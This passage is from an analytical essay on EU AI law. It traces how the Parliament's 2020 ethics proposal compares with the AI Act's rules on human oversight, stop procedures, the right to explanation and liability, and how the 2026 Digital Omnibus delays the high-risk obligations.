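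The Commission took a milder approach. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 kept liability based on fault, but would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament from García del Blanco's group, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. By then, incidents involving AI agents had intensified the debate over who should answer for harm, including harm during testing.

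The new Product Liability Directive did become law. According to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, the EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024. Member states must apply the new version from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, adds that a manufacturer can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it still controls the software. A directive needs national legislation, though, and five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

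The directive would do little for the rejected applicant. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The applicant has lost a chance to earn a salary, and the retailer did not make the software. She may have a better claim under discrimination law, if she can show that penalising career breaks puts women at a particular disadvantage.

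*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that members of the Parliament were split over bringing back AI liability rules. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Product liability law already covers exploding chargers, so new rules would matter more for losses like the applicant's, which involve no injury and no damaged property.

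## How much of this reached the AI Act?

The AI Act refers directly to the 2020 resolution. Recital 8, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the law "ensures the protection of ethical principles, as specifically requested by the European Parliament", and a footnote names the resolution. The Commission's original bill of 21 April 2021 already contained this sentence. In the accompanying memorandum, the Commission wrote that it had taken the resolution into account. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised to answer the Parliament's Article 225 requests with legislation.

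The footnote shows that the Commission's drafters knew the 2020 proposal, but not that they borrowed from it. A simpler explanation for many of the similarities is that both texts draw on the 2019 Ethics Guidelines. The AI Act would probably have had rules on oversight, robustness and transparency even without García del Blanco's report. Better evidence of influence would be an idea that is in the 2020 text, missing from the Commission's bill but present in the final law. A few such ideas exist, and most passed through the same parliamentary committee.

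### The Legal Affairs Committee's second attempt

Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's work on the bill. The Legal Affairs Committee, which had produced the 2020 report, had a smaller role but kept "certain exclusive powers", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. Estrella Durá, a Spanish Socialist, says these powers covered the articles on transparency, human oversight, additional transparency measures and codes of conduct. The committee therefore had a second chance to write rules on the main subjects of the 2020 proposal.

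Durá, a party colleague, describes García del Blanco as the Parliament's negotiator for the committee, which may overstate his role a little. The committee's rapporteur was Axel Voss, and Parltrack's *Shadow opinions of Ibán García del Blanco* lists García del Blanco as a shadow rapporteur, who negotiates for a political group but does not write the draft. Their roles had been reversed in 2020, when Voss was amending García del Blanco's text.

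The Commission's bill required a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) added that the system should come to a halt "in a safe state", unless stopping it would increase the risks or harm its performance. The final law includes the safe state but not the exception. Recital 10 of the 2020 proposal included a call for a fail-safe shutdown, so the safe-state requirement is probably the clearest link between García del Blanco's report and the AI Act.

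On other points, the committee kept less closely to its earlier work. In 2020 it had asked for "full human oversight at any time". Two years later it wanted oversight to be proportionate to the risks, and it proposed that overseers should "sufficiently" understand a system, where the Commission had written "fully". It did return to a concern of the 2020 resolution when it tried to delete the bill's exemption for military AI, but the exemption survived.

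### The two texts side by side

The final text is the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The table sets its main provisions on high-risk systems beside those of the 2020 proposal. (The duty to give notice in Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk.)

| Subject | 2020 proposal | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of oversight | Full, at any time | Effective while the system is in use, in proportion to the risk (Article 14) |
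| Stopping a system | Alter or halt it when needed; a recital adds fail-safe shutdown and return to an earlier state | A stop procedure that ends in a safe state (Article 14) |
| The overseer | No requirements | Competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| Records | Documentation and reproducible operations | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26) |
| Accuracy | Indicate how likely errors are | State the level of accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups (Articles 13 and 15) |
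| Notice | Tell users they are dealing with AI | Tell people who interact directly with AI, unless it is obvious (Article 50) |
| People affected | Right to redress | Right to an explanation (Article 86) |
| Assessment | By a public authority | Usually by the provider itself |

The AI Act defines "deployer" more narrowly than the 2020 proposal did. A deployer is now anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority in a professional activity, while the company that sells the system under its own name is the provider. A retailer that ranks job applicants with bought-in software is a deployer under both the 2020 proposal and the AI Act. A private person who uses a high-risk AI system at home had duties under the proposal but has none as a deployer under the Act. The Commission's bill and the committee's 2022 opinion call the deployer a "user".

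### Human oversight became more specific

Article 14 drops the words "full" and "at any time". This sounds like a serious loss, but nobody could have said exactly what full oversight required. In exchange, the AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
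- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The provider must supply the system in a way that makes all this possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission's bill had left deployers to organise oversight as they saw fit. The Legal Affairs Committee asked for overseers with AI literacy, support and authority, and the Council soon proposed something similar, so both contributed to the final requirement.

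This fixes one of the main problems in the earlier benefits office example, because someone at the office must now have the authority to act. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk to claimants' rights, it must also suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act.

Article 14, like Article 7 before it, also does not specify whether the overseer should see single files or weekly totals. The AI Act doesn't require the office to restore an earlier version of the software or reopen the claims it has already refused. The rule on automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list, because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of it, and a warning was not enough in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

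The AI Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

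### What the rejected applicant gains

The woman whom the retailer's software ranked 180th is an "affected person" under the AI Act. The Legal Affairs Committee wanted to define that term in 2022, but the final law uses it without a definition. The retailer must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her. The articles of the 2020 proposal had no such duty.

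Article 86 also gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. These could well include how the software treated her parental leave, which would give her something to challenge. The retailer might object that it never took a decision about her, because the recruiter stopped reading after the top 40. This would be a poor argument, since the ranking is why nobody read her application, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

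The AI Act leaves the black-box problem from 2020 unresolved. In its 2022 opinion, the committee accepted that some systems' decisions cannot be explained beyond the initial input data, and wanted this to be stated clearly. It also wanted the instructions for use to specify how far a system's decisions can be explained. The final Article 13 has a similar but weaker rule, which requires the instructions to describe any technical means of explaining the output "where applicable". A provider can therefore sell a recruitment system that offers very little explanation of its output, although a retailer that buys one may struggle to meet its own duty under Article 86.

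Article 13 is better than the 2020 text on error rates, because it asks for performance figures for specific groups "when appropriate".

The AI Act is weaker on complaints than the 2020 framework. Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work, whereas the 2020 framework would have required it to assess compliance. The Act also creates no general right to compensation, so people seeking compensation still depend on other laws.

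### What the legislators left out and what they added

The largest omission from the AI Act is assessment by a public authority. The provider of recruitment or benefits software decides for itself whether the system is high-risk and whether it complies. It may conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles people. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need such checks, such as many medical devices. The Act also drops the ethical certificate. Instead, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, as manufacturers of toys and household appliances do.

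Public authorities would have needed a large staff of AI specialists to examine every high-risk system in the EU, so there is a practical case for letting providers assess their own. But a provider has an interest in a favourable result.

The additions partly answer Chander and Jakubowska's complaint about the lack of red lines. The AI Act bans some uses outright, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, emotion recognition at work and in schools. It restricts live facial recognition by the police but does not ban it completely. It also creates an EU database of high-risk systems. The public can read most of the database, but not the entries for policing and migration.

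The AI Act also adds rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The 2020 proposal sorted systems by sector and use, which does not work well for a model that can both draft letters and screen CVs. The Commission's 2021 bill had no special rules for such models either. Developers must now document their models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

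### Principles for all AI

In 2022 the Legal Affairs Committee tried to revive the 2020 proposal's idea of a short article covering every AI system. Under its new Article 4a, all AI operators "shall respect" six general principles. The principles follow the headings of the 2019 guidelines but leave out accountability, which is a strange omission for a law.

The full Parliament included a version of the article in its negotiating position of 14 June 2023. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) softened the duty to making "best efforts" and specified that it created no new obligations for ordinary systems. The article was then dropped during negotiations with the Council. Recital 27 of the final law lists the guidelines' seven principles but describes them as non-binding, and Article 95 encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

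The loss was mostly symbolic. Even the committee's version relied on voluntary standards and codes for systems that are not high-risk, so it would have been hard to enforce against a music recommender, for example. It might have had more effect on technical standards, because it would have required standards bodies to treat the principles as outcomes to achieve.

A companion article on AI literacy did survive as Article 4 of the AI Act. It required providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. The next change to the law altered this article.

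### García del Blanco's verdict

García del Blanco spoke briefly in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). He traced the bill back to the ethics text of 2020, "del que fui ponente" ("for which I was rapporteur"). He called the result technically sound and said it dealt with all the problems that the use of AI could create. He also said that it put the human being at the centre and could serve as a compass for other countries.

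"All the problems" was an overstatement even then. He was also praising the Parliament's opening position, which still included the general principles and was therefore stricter than the final law. Karen Melchior welcomed the rights to an explanation and to recourse, and said AI decisions "should never be final".

Voss was much less happy. He said in the same debate that the bill was still unbalanced and that many of the proposals came from fear. He also warned that the Commission and the standards bodies now had to deliver guidance and technical standards in time, which they did not do.

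### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law came into force, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. It does not change the wording of the articles on human oversight.

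According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules on general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original timetable. A company must therefore already tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, but it does not yet have to assign a competent person to oversee software that rejects job applicants.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on it today would probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

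The law also has a grace period for older systems, which makes the delay longer. If a company puts a recruitment system on the market in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so the benefits office could run its old software for almost three more years. Most commercial software changes often, which should limit the problem, but the rule gives companies a reason to release early and avoid major improvements.

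Supporters of the delay argue that companies could not reasonably comply in 2026. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE pointed out in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the standards would not be ready, the guidance was still pending and several member states were still setting up their authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, also reported delays to the standards and to the choice of national authorities. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means and may discover years later that an authority disagrees. Large companies can pay lawyers to make that judgement, but small ones often can't.

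EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* argued that the Commission should have supported the AI Act with guidance, resources and strong enforcement instead of reopening it before some of its most important safeguards had begun to apply. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that some experts and members of the Parliament also regretted the delay.

DIGITALEUROPE's facts were right, but they do not quite support its claim that compliance was "not realistically possible". Standards make compliance easier, but companies can comply without them. The retailer does not need a European standard to choose a competent overseer and give that person the power to stop the software. A shorter delay for the technical requirements, with the deployers' duties starting on time, would have addressed much of the industry's complaint. But in countries without a working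 authority, those duties might have gone unenforced.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers now have to "support the development" of their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains in Article 26, but does not apply until December 2027.

### Standards and guidelines on oversight

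In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk requirements, including human oversight. The standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A good standard could settle questions that Article 14 leaves open, such as whether an overseer should see totals as well as single cases, or how to test that a stop procedure works.

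When the Parliament and the Council finished the Omnibus in June 2026, they gave the late standards as one of their main reasons for the new dates. They also widened the guidelines the Commission must write. These already had to cover Articles 8 to 15, including human oversight by design, and must now also cover deployers' duties in Article 26. This change is useful because the deployer decides how much time and authority an overseer gets. The legislators set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on overlaps with product law, but the Commission need only issue the guidelines on oversight "in due time".
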